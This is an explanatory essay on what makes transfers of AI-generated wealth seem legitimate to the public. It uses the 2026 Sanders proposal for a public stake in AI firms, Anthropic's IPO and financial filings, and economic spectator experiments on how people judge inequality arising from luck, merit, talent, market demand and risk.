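# Public legitimacy of sharing AI-generated wealth and what shapes it

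## What is being shared, and what makes a transfer legitimate

Artificial intelligence (AI) has made a few companies and their shareholders very rich in a short time. In 2026, politicians and several of these companies proposed ways to share part of that wealth with the public, including taxes on profits, levies paid in company shares, publicly owned investment funds, yearly cheques and voluntary gifts. How such a plan fares depends partly on its economics and partly on whether people think the transfer is rightful, and people can disagree about whether the same plan is fair or a theft.

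On 1 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, published a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argued that AI learned from the books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations of generations of people, and so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity." He wanted the largest AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund, and on 18 June he introduced a bill to that effect. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI "czar", called the plan "straight up confiscation of property", as quoted in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* also described the proposed tax as "a euphemism for confiscation".

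Each side accuses the other of taking something. Sanders wrote that AI companies had "essentially stolen" the creative work of millions and that it was time to "reclaim it". Sacks's word, "confiscation", assumes that the shareholders rightfully hold what the fund would get. The dispute is therefore largely about who owned what before any tax. Below, "confiscation" means the perception, expressed by Sacks, that a transfer takes what its owners rightfully hold, whether or not a court would agree.

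### Where AI wealth sits

The phrase "AI wealth" covers several things that behave very differently once somebody tries to share them.

The largest is the value of shares. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first sold stock to the public on 19 November 2026. It was valued at $1.5 trillion at its debut (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*) and briefly passed $2 trillion the same day (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*). It finished its first trading week, which lasted two days, at $1.6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). Menlo and Lightspeed, named in that last title, are venture capital firms, which invest in young companies.

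A valuation of this kind is the latest price of one share multiplied by the number of shares in existence, most of which did not change hands that week. It therefore reflects what the most recent buyers would pay for a claim on profits they expect in later years, and the price would fall if all the holders tried to sell at once. Owners get money only when somebody buys their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before listing, states on its cover that the company receives nothing when existing holders sell their shares in the offering.

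Profit is what remains of a company's sales after its costs, and Anthropic had little or none while its valuation soared. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and lost $693 million on its operations. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, mostly because it had borrowed by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of what it owed those lenders, and accounting rules made it record the $72.4 billion increase as a loss. Hardly any of that loss was paid in cash, and the same rise in value made investors much richer on paper.

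The third quarter was similar, with revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A tax on operating profit would therefore have raised nothing that quarter, while half of Anthropic's shares were worth about $800 billion at the end of the first trading week. Sanders chose to tax stock for this reason, calling it "far more valuable" than profits. The drawback is that the value of the stake changes with the share price. Even if the levy itself did not affect the price, half the shares would have been worth $750 billion at the debut and more than $1 trillion at the peak. A fund holding shares in a company without profits also has no cash to hand out unless it sells shares or borrows.

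Paper wealth is still real, because people can sell it, borrow against it, and in many cases vote with it. People can get rich even when a company reports an operating loss, but the $1.6 trillion is not all available as cash.

The big profits of late 2026 went to the companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia, which designs the processors that much of the industry runs on, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) put net income at $65.3 billion, nearly four times Anthropic's revenue for its latest quarter. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion in cash to shareholders that quarter. Some of what customers pay an AI developer goes to firms like Nvidia. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, according to Nolan, most of it for computing and infrastructure.

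Staff also hold part of the wealth, much of it as shares, though Anthropic's accounts give only a rough idea of how much. The company reported an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, which excludes share-based pay and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Combined with Nolan's figures, this implies roughly $1 billion of share-based pay in that quarter, for a workforce of about 5,300. Arguments about oligarchs can easily overlook that a levy on the company's stock reaches these employees as well as the founders and venture funds.

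When a tool is worth more to customers than its price, they keep the difference, and no balance sheet records that gain. One small measure of it appears in Anthropic's filing. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue between the second and third quarters, and that money stayed with customers. This kind of sharing needs no legislation, but people benefit in proportion to how much they buy, and a worker who has lost a job to the same tool may buy none.

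### Rent, windfall and the vocabulary of sharing

*Economic rent* is income above the amount needed to bring about the work or investment. If an oil field can cover its costs and give its investors an ordinary return at $20 a barrel, and oil sells for $80, then $60 of the price of each barrel is rent. In principle, a government can take this rent without losing the activity, since the owner would drill even without it.

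For AI companies, it is hard to separate rent from the return needed to attract investment. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that the direct cost of what it sold used up only about a quarter of its sales. Some of that margin is surely rent, and many people would see it that way, but gross margin leaves out research costs and doesn't measure the potential payoff early backers needed before they took the risk. The chance of an enormous payoff may be part of what attracts investment, yet once the investment has succeeded, nearly everything above running costs looks like rent. Supporters of a levy tend to reason from the profits after success, while opponents tend to reason from the incentives before the investment.

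A *windfall* is a large gain that its recipient did not plan for or cause. A gas producer whose price doubles because a war has closed a rival's pipeline has a windfall. Rent and windfalls overlap but are not the same. A founder who spent ten years pursuing a fortune and got one may be collecting a good deal of rent but no windfall. Calling a gain a windfall implies that it was unearned, so using the word loosely can take that for granted without argument. The Next Web did this in June when it wrote that Washington was now arguing over how much of "AI's windfall" the public should share.

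A *dividend* is a payment to owners out of what they own, such as the 25 cents a share that Nvidia pays its stockholders each quarter. A *resource dividend* extends this to a whole population. Alaska, for example, invested part of its oil revenue and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. The money comes from a *public wealth fund*, which the state or the public owns and whose returns go to public purposes or to citizens. Norway's fund, built from oil money, is worth more than $2 trillion.

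A *stock levy* is a one-time tax that a company pays in shares instead of money. If a company has 100 shares and the law makes it issue 100 more to a public fund, no cash leaves the company and existing shareholders keep all their shares, but each share is now a claim on half as much of the company. A venture firm's $25 billion stake would fall to $12.5 billion if the company's total value stayed the same. The Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, works this way, with new shares going to the Treasury until it holds half. Sanders and Sacks disagree about whether the existing shareholders would be paying a tax or losing property.

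### What perceived legitimacy means

*Perceived legitimacy* is the public's judgement that a transfer is rightful, including among people who lose by it or dislike its sponsor. The judgement of these groups matters most, because people who expect a cheque or admire the sponsor have reasons to approve that have little to do with whether the transfer is right.

Legitimacy therefore differs from popularity. In a post of 5 June that Gizmodo reproduced, Sacks said he was no fan of "arbitrary confiscations of wealth" but could see why the plan resonated, "including with many on the right". He attributed this to AI executives who had talked up the dangers of their own products. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports his joke that he could almost support the proposal "as a stupidity tax". If he is right about the mood, part of the support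 for the plan comes from a wish to punish, and a measure that wins a majority that way can lose it when the anger passes.

Whether a transfer is legal is a separate question from whether the public thinks it is right. The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half of the companies' stock would breach the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts would have the final say on that, but people resent some valid taxes and would welcome some measures that judges strike down. Court rulings and public opinion do affect each other, and a defeat in court would make the charge of "confiscation" more credible.

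Legitimacy is also different from justice. Whether a transfer is just is a question for moral argument, and the public can get it wrong. If a philosopher showed that AI fortunes belong largely to everyone but failed to persuade most voters, a transfer of that wealth would be just but illegitimate in the sense meant here. The evidence in the following sections is about what people accept, and it cannot show what they ought to accept.

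A voluntary gift avoids the charge of confiscation, but people can still object to it. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered Senator Sanders a voluntary 5% of profits, Sanders dismissed it as buying off the public, according to The Next Web. People who think the public already owns a share will see a gift as too small and on the wrong terms. A transfer can therefore fail because it takes too much from its payers or because it concedes too little to its recipients.

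### Four signs to look for

Nobody can directly observe whether people judge a plan to be rightful, and asking them "is this legitimate?" mostly measures whether they like it. Four kinds of evidence come closer to measuring that judgement, and all the later sections use them.

One is support among people who would pay. Their agreement counts for more because it goes against their self-interest. Sanders cited OpenAI and Anthropic as backers of public wealth funds. Both have proposed such funds, but that doesn't mean they would accept losing half their stock. Payers may also back a mild plan to avoid a harsher one.

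Another is support that survives opposing arguments. A pollster can measure it as *net support after argument*, the percentage of supporters minus the percentage of opponents once respondents have read a case for and a case against. If a plan starts with 60% for and 30% against, its net support is 30 points. If reading both cases moves opinion to 48% for and 42% against, net support drops to 6 points, so most of the initial lead did not survive the arguments. Real campaigns are longer, louder and less balanced than two paragraphs in a survey, so even a good score probably overstates how well support would hold up in one.

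It takes years to see whether a transfer survives a change of government, so this test can help judge older schemes but not a bill in 2026. The telling case is a party that opposed a transfer, won power and left it in place. Even then, the party may not have changed its mind, and may have kept the transfer out of habit or fear of angering the recipients.

The last consideration is willingness to comply. People who regard a tax as rightful tend to pay it without hiding assets, suing or leaving. Critics quoted by The Center Square predicted that the Sanders bill would push AI companies offshore. Such moves would be ambiguous evidence of whether owners see the tax as rightful, since a company may move only to save money even if its owners think the tax is fair, and another may stay because it can't leave.

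These signs can conflict. People may comply with a scheme without protest, yet it may collapse after the next election. Payers may support it in polls until opponents advertise against it. This kind of evidence best supports calling a transfer legitimate when the signs agree and come from people with different interests.

### Five parts of the judgement

The June dispute involves five separate questions, though it sounds like a single disagreement over property, and people can agree on some while disputing the rest.

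The source of the gain is how someone made the money, whether through effort, skill, a brave choice, or luck. Someone who thinks Anthropic's founders earned their billions will view any levy differently from someone who thinks they were lucky to be working on the technology when it matured.

The claim on the inputs is about who has a right to what the wealth was made from. Sanders's argument rests mainly on this claim, and his critics attack it first. According to *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned, whereas the AI companies are private.

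The timing of the rule matters because investors put their money in under one set of terms. A *retroactive rule* applies to gains made before the rule existed. A levy on shares that gained their value before the law was passed is close to retroactive, even if the tax falls due afterwards. Governments do change the taxes on things people already own, so timing alone can hardly settle whether the levy is legitimate, but it probably explains some of the force of Sacks's word "arbitrary".

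A treasury, an independent fund or the citizens themselves can hold the money. Under the Sanders bill, a commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. In his longest objection, Sacks feared a "corporate-government fusion" in which the state would use its stake to control what AI tells people. That objection has little to do with shareholders' losses, and someone could share it while thinking the companies deserve no sympathy.

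The visible return is what people can see coming back to them, which may be a cheque, a clinic or nothing noticeable. President Trump, who was discussing a federal "partnership" with the AI companies that same week, described its purpose bluntly, telling reporters that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better."

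## How experiments measure whether people accept unequal incomes

A poll can ask whether AI founders deserve their billions, but the answers are hard to interpret because people can say no for different reasons. One person may think nobody should be that rich. Another may be happy for skilled people to get rich but doubt that these founders were especially skilled. Evidence of the founders' skill could change only the second person's mind.

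Economists can separate views about fairness from beliefs about facts by asking people to divide real money whose origin they know for certain. In a *spectator experiment*, people decide how to split real earnings between two workers and keep none of the money themselves, so self-interest can't explain their choices. The economist James Konow ran an early version with students in Los Angeles, who mostly paid each worker in proportion to what that worker had produced, according to a review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), *Attitudes to inequality*. Students are only a small part of the public, but Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, gave this kind of choice to 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. Much later work builds on their design.

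### Two workers and six dollars

The researchers hired 1,334 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker received $2 for taking part and did three short assignments, two unscrambling sentences and one recognising codes. For each assignment, the researchers paired the workers and provisionally awarded $6 to one member of each pair and nothing to the other. The workers learned how the researchers would pick the winner but not who had won. They also knew that a third person would see the result and could change it.

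That third person is called the spectator. Each spectator made one decision about one pair of workers. The spectator could leave the split at $6 and $0 or move any whole number of dollars, up to all six, to the worker with nothing. Within a few days, the two workers received the amounts the spectator chose.

The researchers randomly gave each spectator one of three versions of the situation, called treatments. In the *luck treatment*, a lottery decided which worker got the $6. In the *merit treatment*, the more productive worker got it. In the *efficiency treatment*, a lottery decided again, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker received. An equal split therefore left each worker with $2, and the remaining $2 disappeared. This loss represents the common objection that taxes and transfers waste resources.

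Because spectators were randomly assigned to a version, the three groups should be alike in other respects. If spectators leave more inequality in the merit treatment than in the luck treatment, the reason must be how the winner got the money. The comparison therefore measures how much weight people give to *desert*, the idea that a person has earned an income by effort, choice or ability.

Some smaller details rule out other explanations. The researchers did not announce the $6 before the work began, so spectators had no reason to think workers had tried harder in one treatment than in another. Workers never found out about their provisional earnings, so spectators could move the money without disappointing anyone who was counting on it. Spectators also didn't know the workers' nationality, so neither Americans nor Norwegians had a reason to feel closer to them.

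### Turning a split into a number

The researchers measure *inequality acceptance*, meaning how unequal a split the spectator leaves in place, as the difference between the two incomes divided by their total:

inequality = |income of A − income of B| ÷ (income of A + income of B)

For a split of $6 and $0, this gives 6 ÷ 6 = 1, the maximum. For $4.50 and $1.50 it gives 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and for $3 and $3 it gives 0. With two people, the result equals the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of a country's income inequality. The $4.50 option comes from a later study in 60 countries. Spectators in the 2020 experiment chose whole dollars, so their intermediate options included $5 and $1 (0.67) and $4 and $2 (0.33).

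Dividing by the total keeps the measure usable when some of the money is lost. In the 60-country version of the efficiency treatment, the middle option left the workers with $3.60 and $1.20, and $1.20 was lost. The difference is $2.40 and the total is $4.80, so the score is again 0.5. A higher average score under the efficiency treatment therefore shows that spectators chose more unequal splits. Giving all $6 to the losing worker also scores 1, but fewer than 1% of spectators gave the loser more than the winner.

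Almås and colleagues interpret the choices with a simple model. Let *y* be the share of the money that the spectator gives to the worker with nothing, and *m* the share that the spectator thinks fair. Moving money has a cost *c*, and β (beta) is the weight that the spectator puts on fairness relative to that cost. The spectator chooses *y* to make this as large as possible:

V = −(β/2)(y − m)² − c·y

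The solution is y = m − c/β. When moving money is free, *c* is zero and the spectator gives the share that seems fair, so any difference in giving between the luck and merit treatments must come from a difference in *m*. When moving money is costly, the spectator gives less than the fair share by c/β. For example, at a cost of 0.5, somebody who thinks half is fair would give 40% if their β is 5 and 49% if it is 50.

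### Meritocrats, libertarians and egalitarians

The experiment also estimates how many people hold each of three common views of fairness. An *egalitarian* wants equal pay whatever caused the difference. A *meritocrat* accepts a difference that comes from performance and rejects one that comes from luck. A *libertarian*, in the narrow sense economists use here, accepts both.

No spectator in the 2020 study saw more than one treatment, so the researchers couldn't say which view any individual held. They worked out the shares by comparing groups:

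- Share of egalitarians = share who split equally in the merit treatment.
- Share of libertarians = share who left everything with the lottery winner in the luck treatment.
- Share of meritocrats = share who gave more to the better performer in the merit treatment, minus share who gave more to the lottery winner in the luck treatment.

The subtraction in the last formula takes out the people who would favour a winner of any kind.

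| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally after a contest of performance = **egalitarians** | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Left all $6 with the lottery winner = **libertarians** | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| **Meritocrats** | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Nobody's type (the remainder) | 17.8% | 8.1% |

In the American sample, equal splits fell from 53.5% after a lottery to 15.3% after a contest, a drop of 38.2 points. This drop nearly equals the share of meritocrats, because almost everyone who didn't split equally favoured the winner. The published share is slightly lower, at 37.5%, because a few spectators favoured the loser. The same subtraction for Norway gives 42.8 points, against a published 42.5%.

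### What Americans and Norwegians chose

Averaged over the three treatments, American spectators left an inequality of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. When performance instead of a lottery determined who earned the money, spectators left 0.195 more inequality in the United States and 0.152 more in Norway. If the treatment groups were of equal size, these figures imply American averages of roughly 0.36 after a lottery and 0.56 when performance decided, and Norwegian averages of roughly 0.17 and 0.32.

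A score of 0.56 corresponds to the better performer keeping about $4.70 and the other worker getting about $1.30. Americans who knew that the winner had outperformed the loser still moved about a fifth of the money to the loser, on average. People can respect earned income and also support some transfer from those who earned it, which matters for any plan to share AI wealth that stops well short of equal shares.

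The cost of moving money had a negligible effect on how much inequality people left. When half of every dollar taken from the winner was destroyed, the inequality Americans left rose by 0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 58.1% of them still split the remainder equally. In Norway the increase was 0.049 and only weakly significant. These results fit poorly with economists' tendency to present redistribution as a trade-off between equality and efficiency.

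The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but libertarians were twice as common in the United States and egalitarians twice as common in Norway. Conservatives left more inequality than other voters in both countries (0.51 against 0.40 in the United States and 0.32 against 0.19 in Norway). Nationality mattered more than party, as Norwegian conservatives left less inequality than Americans who were not conservative.

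### The same choice in sixty countries

In *Fairness Across the World* (2025), Almås, Cappelen and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold about 80% of the world's population. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study on 7 September 2026. The polling firm Gallup collected the data in 2018, interviewing at least 1,000 people in each country. Spectators in every country decided how to split the $6, adjusted for local prices, between workers from the same online marketplace. They chose among three splits: 6/0, 4.5/1.5 and 3/3.

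In a draft of the study, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) estimated that basing income on performance rather than luck raised accepted inequality by 0.259 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to about 26 in every 100 spectators switching from an equal split to leaving the winner everything. Making redistribution costly raised accepted inequality by 0.050. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, reporting on the 2025 version, gives a larger effect for performance, with average inequality of 0.366 after a lottery, 0.678 after a contest, and 0.417 when redistribution was costly. In both versions, performance raised accepted inequality at least five times as much as costly redistribution did.

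Countries differed mainly in how much inequality from luck people accepted. When a lottery decided the winner, spectators in Norway left the least inequality, followed by those in Canada and the Netherlands. Spectators in China left the most, followed by those in Vietnam and India. Learning that the winner had performed better made the smallest difference in India and China and the largest in Canada and Australia. Americans ranked near the middle in accepting inequality from luck, but only spectators in Vietnam, Estonia and China accepted more inequality from performance. An American audience may therefore be unusually sensitive to claims that a fortune was earned.

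Meritocrats are more common in richer countries. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between the share of meritocrats in a country and the logarithm of its national income per person. They can't tell which causes which. People living under meritocratic institutions may come to see them as fair, or people who already believe in merit may build such institutions.

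The Asian results also need careful interpretation, because a spectator can have several reasons to leave the money alone. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that some cultures don't recognise luck at all and see a meaning in whatever happens. People in such cultures may not see a lottery win as arbitrary. A spectator may also feel that a stranger's pay is none of their business. The attitude seems to form early, since Tungodden and two colleagues found that Chinese five-year-olds accepted inequality caused by luck almost as readily as Chinese adults did.

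### From the game to political views

The Gallup interviews also asked people why the rich in their country are richer than the poor and whether the government should reduce the gap. People who left less inequality in the experiment were more likely to want the government to act. So were people who attributed wealth to luck, family background, crime or selfishness. People who attributed it to hard work wanted less government action. The spectators' choices were uncorrelated with their beliefs about why the rich are richer.

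Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, studied how principles and beliefs combine. They asked 1,975 Americans to decide about both a lottery winner and a better performer, and used the decisions to classify each person. They classified 49.7% as meritocrats, 11.9% as egalitarians and 5.3% as libertarians, while a third fitted no type. They then compared these people's support for policies such as universal health care and higher unemployment benefits.

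Egalitarians supported such policies more than libertarians did, by 0.88 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The gap between the highest and lowest income brackets was only 0.46. After the researchers allowed for income, background and beliefs about the causes of inequality, the difference between egalitarians and libertarians shrank to 0.53 but remained significant. The results held among rich and poor, among Trump and Biden voters, and among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium.

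Meritocrats who thought inequality came mainly from luck supported redistribution as much as the egalitarians did, and those who thought it came mainly from merit opposed it at least as much as the libertarians did. These beliefs were much less closely tied to the other groups' views on redistribution. If the same pattern applies to AI wealth, arguments about whether the founders were brilliant or lucky will matter most to the meritocrats, who are the biggest group. But Harrs and Sterba compared people who already held different beliefs, so their data can't show that changing a person's belief would change their vote.

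Their work also shows a weakness in using the 0-to-1 score to predict political views. A meritocrat scores low after a lottery and high after a contest, so when each person decides only once, the score mostly reflects whether that person saw a lottery or a contest. Harrs and Sterba show with simulated data that the link between the score and policy views shrinks towards zero as the share of meritocrats grows. Studies that rely on the score alone can therefore understate how much fairness matters to politics.

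The shares of each type are also less certain than they appear in the table. Harrs and Sterba classified 5.3% of Americans as libertarians, far below the 29.4% in the 2020 study. They counted people as libertarians only if they left the money alone in both situations, which is a stricter test, and the two samples may also have differed. The finding that meritocrats are the largest group seems more reliable than any estimate of the number of libertarians.

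### Business students choose differently

The people who write tax law may judge fairness differently from the public. For *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with 271 students in two MBA classes at Cornell, an Ivy League university whose graduates include chief executives and members of Congress.

After a lottery, the students left an inequality of 0.43, compared with 0.29 across four samples of the American public. After a performance contest, they left 0.61, compared with 0.57. The groups differed most in how they reacted to the cost of redistribution. Making redistribution wasteful raised the inequality the students left by 0.21, compared with 0.011 in the 2020 American sample. Among Cornell's undergraduate business students, the rise was 0.198.

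The formulas above also left more of the MBA students unclassified, 44.3% compared with about 19% of the general public. Many of these students were what Preuss and colleagues call "moderates", who took more from a lottery winner than from a better performer but still left the lottery winner with more than the loser. Moderates would probably find a partial levy on AI gains easier to accept than equal shares, even if they attributed the gains to luck.

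It is uncertain how far these results apply to the American elite as a whole. Cornell students do not yet hold positions of power, and business school may attract or produce people who think about waste. Among Americans already in the top 5% by income or wealth, an earlier study by Cohn and colleagues found an inequality of only 0.27 after a lottery, close to the public's average. Sensitivity to waste does seem to extend beyond business schools, though. Preuss and colleagues reanalysed the 2020 data and found that Americans in households earning over $100,000 also left 0.174 more inequality when redistribution was wasteful.

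The average also differs from what a typical member of the public does. In the four American samples, the median score after a lottery (the score of the person in the middle) was about 0.05, while the mean was about 0.30. Most people split lottery money almost equally, and a minority who left the winner everything pulled the average up. A levy that most voters regard as a fair way to share gains from luck could still look reckless to the better-off people who draft it or lobby against it, because they give far more weight to its effect on investment.

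### From a six-dollar split to a tax law

People may be generous with six dollars because the sum is trivial, though the evidence so far suggests that this is a smaller problem than it seems. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that attaching high stakes to people's answers did not significantly change the fairness views they expressed. Harrs and Sterba's European respondents made hypothetical choices, and the main results were the same as for Americans deciding about real pay. But these checks compare real with hypothetical decisions, and they don't show how people judge fortunes a billion times larger. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions* (2026), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), summarises an experiment with more than 7,000 Americans that found substantial acceptance of extreme inequality between a winner and a runner-up, so people don't necessarily object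 to a large gap in itself.

Hufe and Weishaar also found that most people hold intermediate positions, with few strict egalitarians or libertarians. This fits the large unclassified group among the MBA students. The three types help describe the main disagreements but make people look more consistent than they are.

A more serious problem is that spectators know exactly why one worker got the money. Outside the laboratory, luck and effort are mixed together. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) describes experiments in which luck worked through unequal opportunities and spectators couldn't be sure how much it had mattered. They tolerated more inequality as a result, partly because they found it hard to work out what the unequal chances implied. Experiments that assign money by lottery therefore probably overstate how much people will object to a real fortune because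 luck played a part in it, especially if it also took years of work.

Suspicion of the rich has the opposite effect. Spectators judge two strangers who did the same small job, and they have no reason to think badly of either. Rich people in real life have reputations. NHH's *New paper in PNAS* describes a survey that asked more than 26,000 people in 60 countries whether the rich are richer because they have been more selfish. In most countries, more people agreed strongly than gave any other answer. An AI billionaire may therefore get less sympathy than an anonymous worker who won $6, even if both were equally lucky.

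The design also removes self-interest, which helps to isolate views about fairness but leaves out the people who would pay. Another experiment gave Norwegian 15-year-olds a stake in the outcome. Each participant and their partner had earned 50 kroner, about $5, and the participant could divide the combined 100 kroner freely. On average, participants gave their partners less than half, but closer to half than to nothing. Fairness still influenced their choices when it cost them money, but less strongly.

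This method also makes it hard to test the charge of confiscation, because in the main 2020 experiment neither worker had held the $6 or knew about it. Spectators were deciding who would be paid, which is easier to accept than taking back a payment. Almås and colleagues partly tested this in a follow-up with 1,340 spectators by telling some that the workers already knew whether they had won. It made virtually no difference. But having just learned of a $6 lottery win is different from having built a company, borrowed against its value or bought its shares at full price.

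Finally, the money a spectator redistributes goes straight to the other worker, while a tax passes through a government that people may not trust. In the 2020 experiment, more than half of the American spectators split lottery winnings equally, but when the researchers asked whether society should aim to equalise incomes, the most common American answer was complete disagreement. Spectators who left less inequality were more favourable to equalising incomes, so the game and the survey do measure something in common. Many of those who disagreed may think that incomes in the United States reflect merit. Others may think that gains from luck should be shared but not want the federal government to do it.

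## Which kinds of luck people forgive

Unlike a lottery win, an AI fortune combines luck with things its owner did, such as using an unusual gift for mathematics, training in a field shortly before companies began to pay heavily for it, or finishing slightly ahead of a rival. Economists have tested each of these kinds of luck in spectator experiments, and people take back far less of some lucky gains than of others.

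### Talent

*The talent paradox* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of Americans, found that people accept more inequality from talent than from luck. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much control each respondent thought people have over talent and luck. A strict meritocrat, by contrast, should reject income from both, since nobody chooses to be born with a good memory.

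There are two obvious explanations. Talent may seem to belong to a person in a way that a winning ticket does not, or people may care that talent pays only if its holder uses it. One member of the team, Skarpeid (2017), registered an experiment in *Talent as luck?* to separate the two. The plan called for 200 pairs of online workers and 2,000 American spectators, with luck deciding the earnings in every pair. For some pairs the luck would depend on a worker's date of birth, a fixed personal trait, and for others on a random participation number. Some workers would learn about the draw before they worked, so that their work could count as acting on their luck, and others only afterwards.

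*The Talent Paradox* (NHH, 2026) found that whether luck came from a personal trait made no difference to how much inequality people accepted, but acting on the trait did seem to matter. People appear to think others own what they earn by using their talent, even if the talent itself was beyond their control. The researchers say only that this "may" explain the paradox. The study also used a birth date to represent talent, which is a weak proxy.

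*Difficult Merits* (Drucker, 2025) tested something closer to real ability. A short test sorted participants into low, medium and high productivity, and they then turned letters into numbers for 15 minutes at a fixed rate per task. Spectators divided the joint earnings of two workers, knowing both workers' output and productivity. On average, they gave nothing extra to the slower worker. Only spectators who had said it was entirely unfair for talent to determine income gave that worker more.

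That tolerance may depend on people not thinking much about where ability comes from. Drucker describes an experiment by Pogliano in which some spectators learned that genes play a large part in mathematical performance and others that genes play a small part. The first group gave significantly more to the weaker performer.

### Being in demand

A skill can become valuable through no effort of the person who has it. For example, researchers who had worked on neural networks for years did not cause the sudden demand for their skills. Yusof and Sartor (*Market Luck*, 2025) call this market luck, and they tested it by building a small labour market.

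Workers translated ten strings of letters into digits. A random draw gave half the workers a key that produced odd digits and the other half a key that produced even digits, so the two groups did equal work with different "skills". A third participant, the buyer, needed either odd or even sequences to make a product. The buyer paid $6 for the right sequences and used them to earn $8, keeping the $2 difference. The researchers matched each pair of workers with a random buyer, so one worker sold the sequences for $6 and the other sold nothing. American spectators who knew all this then divided the $6.

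Yusof and Sartor express the possible reactions in a formula for the share that a spectator thinks the winner should keep:

fair share = ½ + a × (difference in effort) + b × (market luck)

A strict meritocrat has a *b* of zero and splits the money equally when the workers did the same amount. Spectators on average let the winner keep more. On the 0-to-1 scale, they left an inequality of 0.229 when a coin flip had picked the winner (who kept about $3.70), 0.343 after market luck (about $4.00), and 0.480 when the winner had translated more (about $4.40).

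Further versions of the experiment show which part of the market caused the difference. The last column gives the change from the coin flip, adjusted for the two rounds of data collection.

| How one worker came to get the $6 | Did a buyer profit from the work? | Did the buyer choose the product? | Change in inequality left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random match with a third person who bought nothing | No | No | −0.005 |
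| Random match with a buyer who was given a product | Yes | No | +0.092 |
| Random match with a buyer who chose a product | Yes | Yes | +0.114 |
| Translating more than the other worker | No buyer | No buyer | +0.233 |

Adding a third person made no difference, but when that person profited from the work, spectators became much more willing to let the worker keep the money. The difference between 0.092 and 0.114 is too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to think that someone deserves more for work that turned out to be useful to others, even if by accident.

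Yusof and Sartor found that market luck raised accepted inequality by 17% in France, compared with 50% in the United States. In China, the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chinese spectators already accepted more than twice as much inequality as Americans after a coin flip, so there was less room for an increase.

The researchers also asked 801 Americans to rate more realistic pay gaps from 0 (completely unfair) to 6 (completely fair). A gap from a company lottery scored 1.85, and one from harder work scored 5.42. Gaps from unexpected market changes averaged 3.40, just above the midpoint. Respondents thought these gaps were much fairer when new technology or changing tastes had raised one worker's pay than when automation, imports or immigration had cut the other's. Whether the workers could have seen the change coming made no significant difference.

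### Gambles people chose

Many rich people took a risk that could have ruined them. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) studied how people judge gains from risk-taking. Participants chose between a safe payment and a gamble. The researchers then paired them, and either one member of the pair or a spectator divided the pair's combined earnings.

Suppose people choose between a gamble that pays $10 or nothing and a safe option that pays $4. Someone who cares only about equal opportunity will leave the results alone, because everybody had the same options. Someone who cares only about equal results will divide all the money equally. A third view is that the winner and the loser of the gamble should share the $10 because they made the same choice, but the winner owes nothing to the person who took the $4.

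Many participants cared only about the opportunity, but most favoured some redistribution after the gambles were settled. Many also treated a gap between two gamblers differently from a gap between a gambler and a cautious person. This held both for spectators and for people dividing their own money. A winner's gain is therefore much better protected against the claims of people who declined the risk than against those of people who took the same risk and lost.

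### Winning by a little

In technology markets, the best product often gets most of the customers, even if the runner-up is nearly as good. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Markets* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2018) reproduced this with workers who had ten minutes to solve 24 pattern problems. They could earn 5 cents per correct answer or enter a contest in which the better of two workers earned 15 cents per correct answer and the other earned nothing. Fewer than a third chose the contest.

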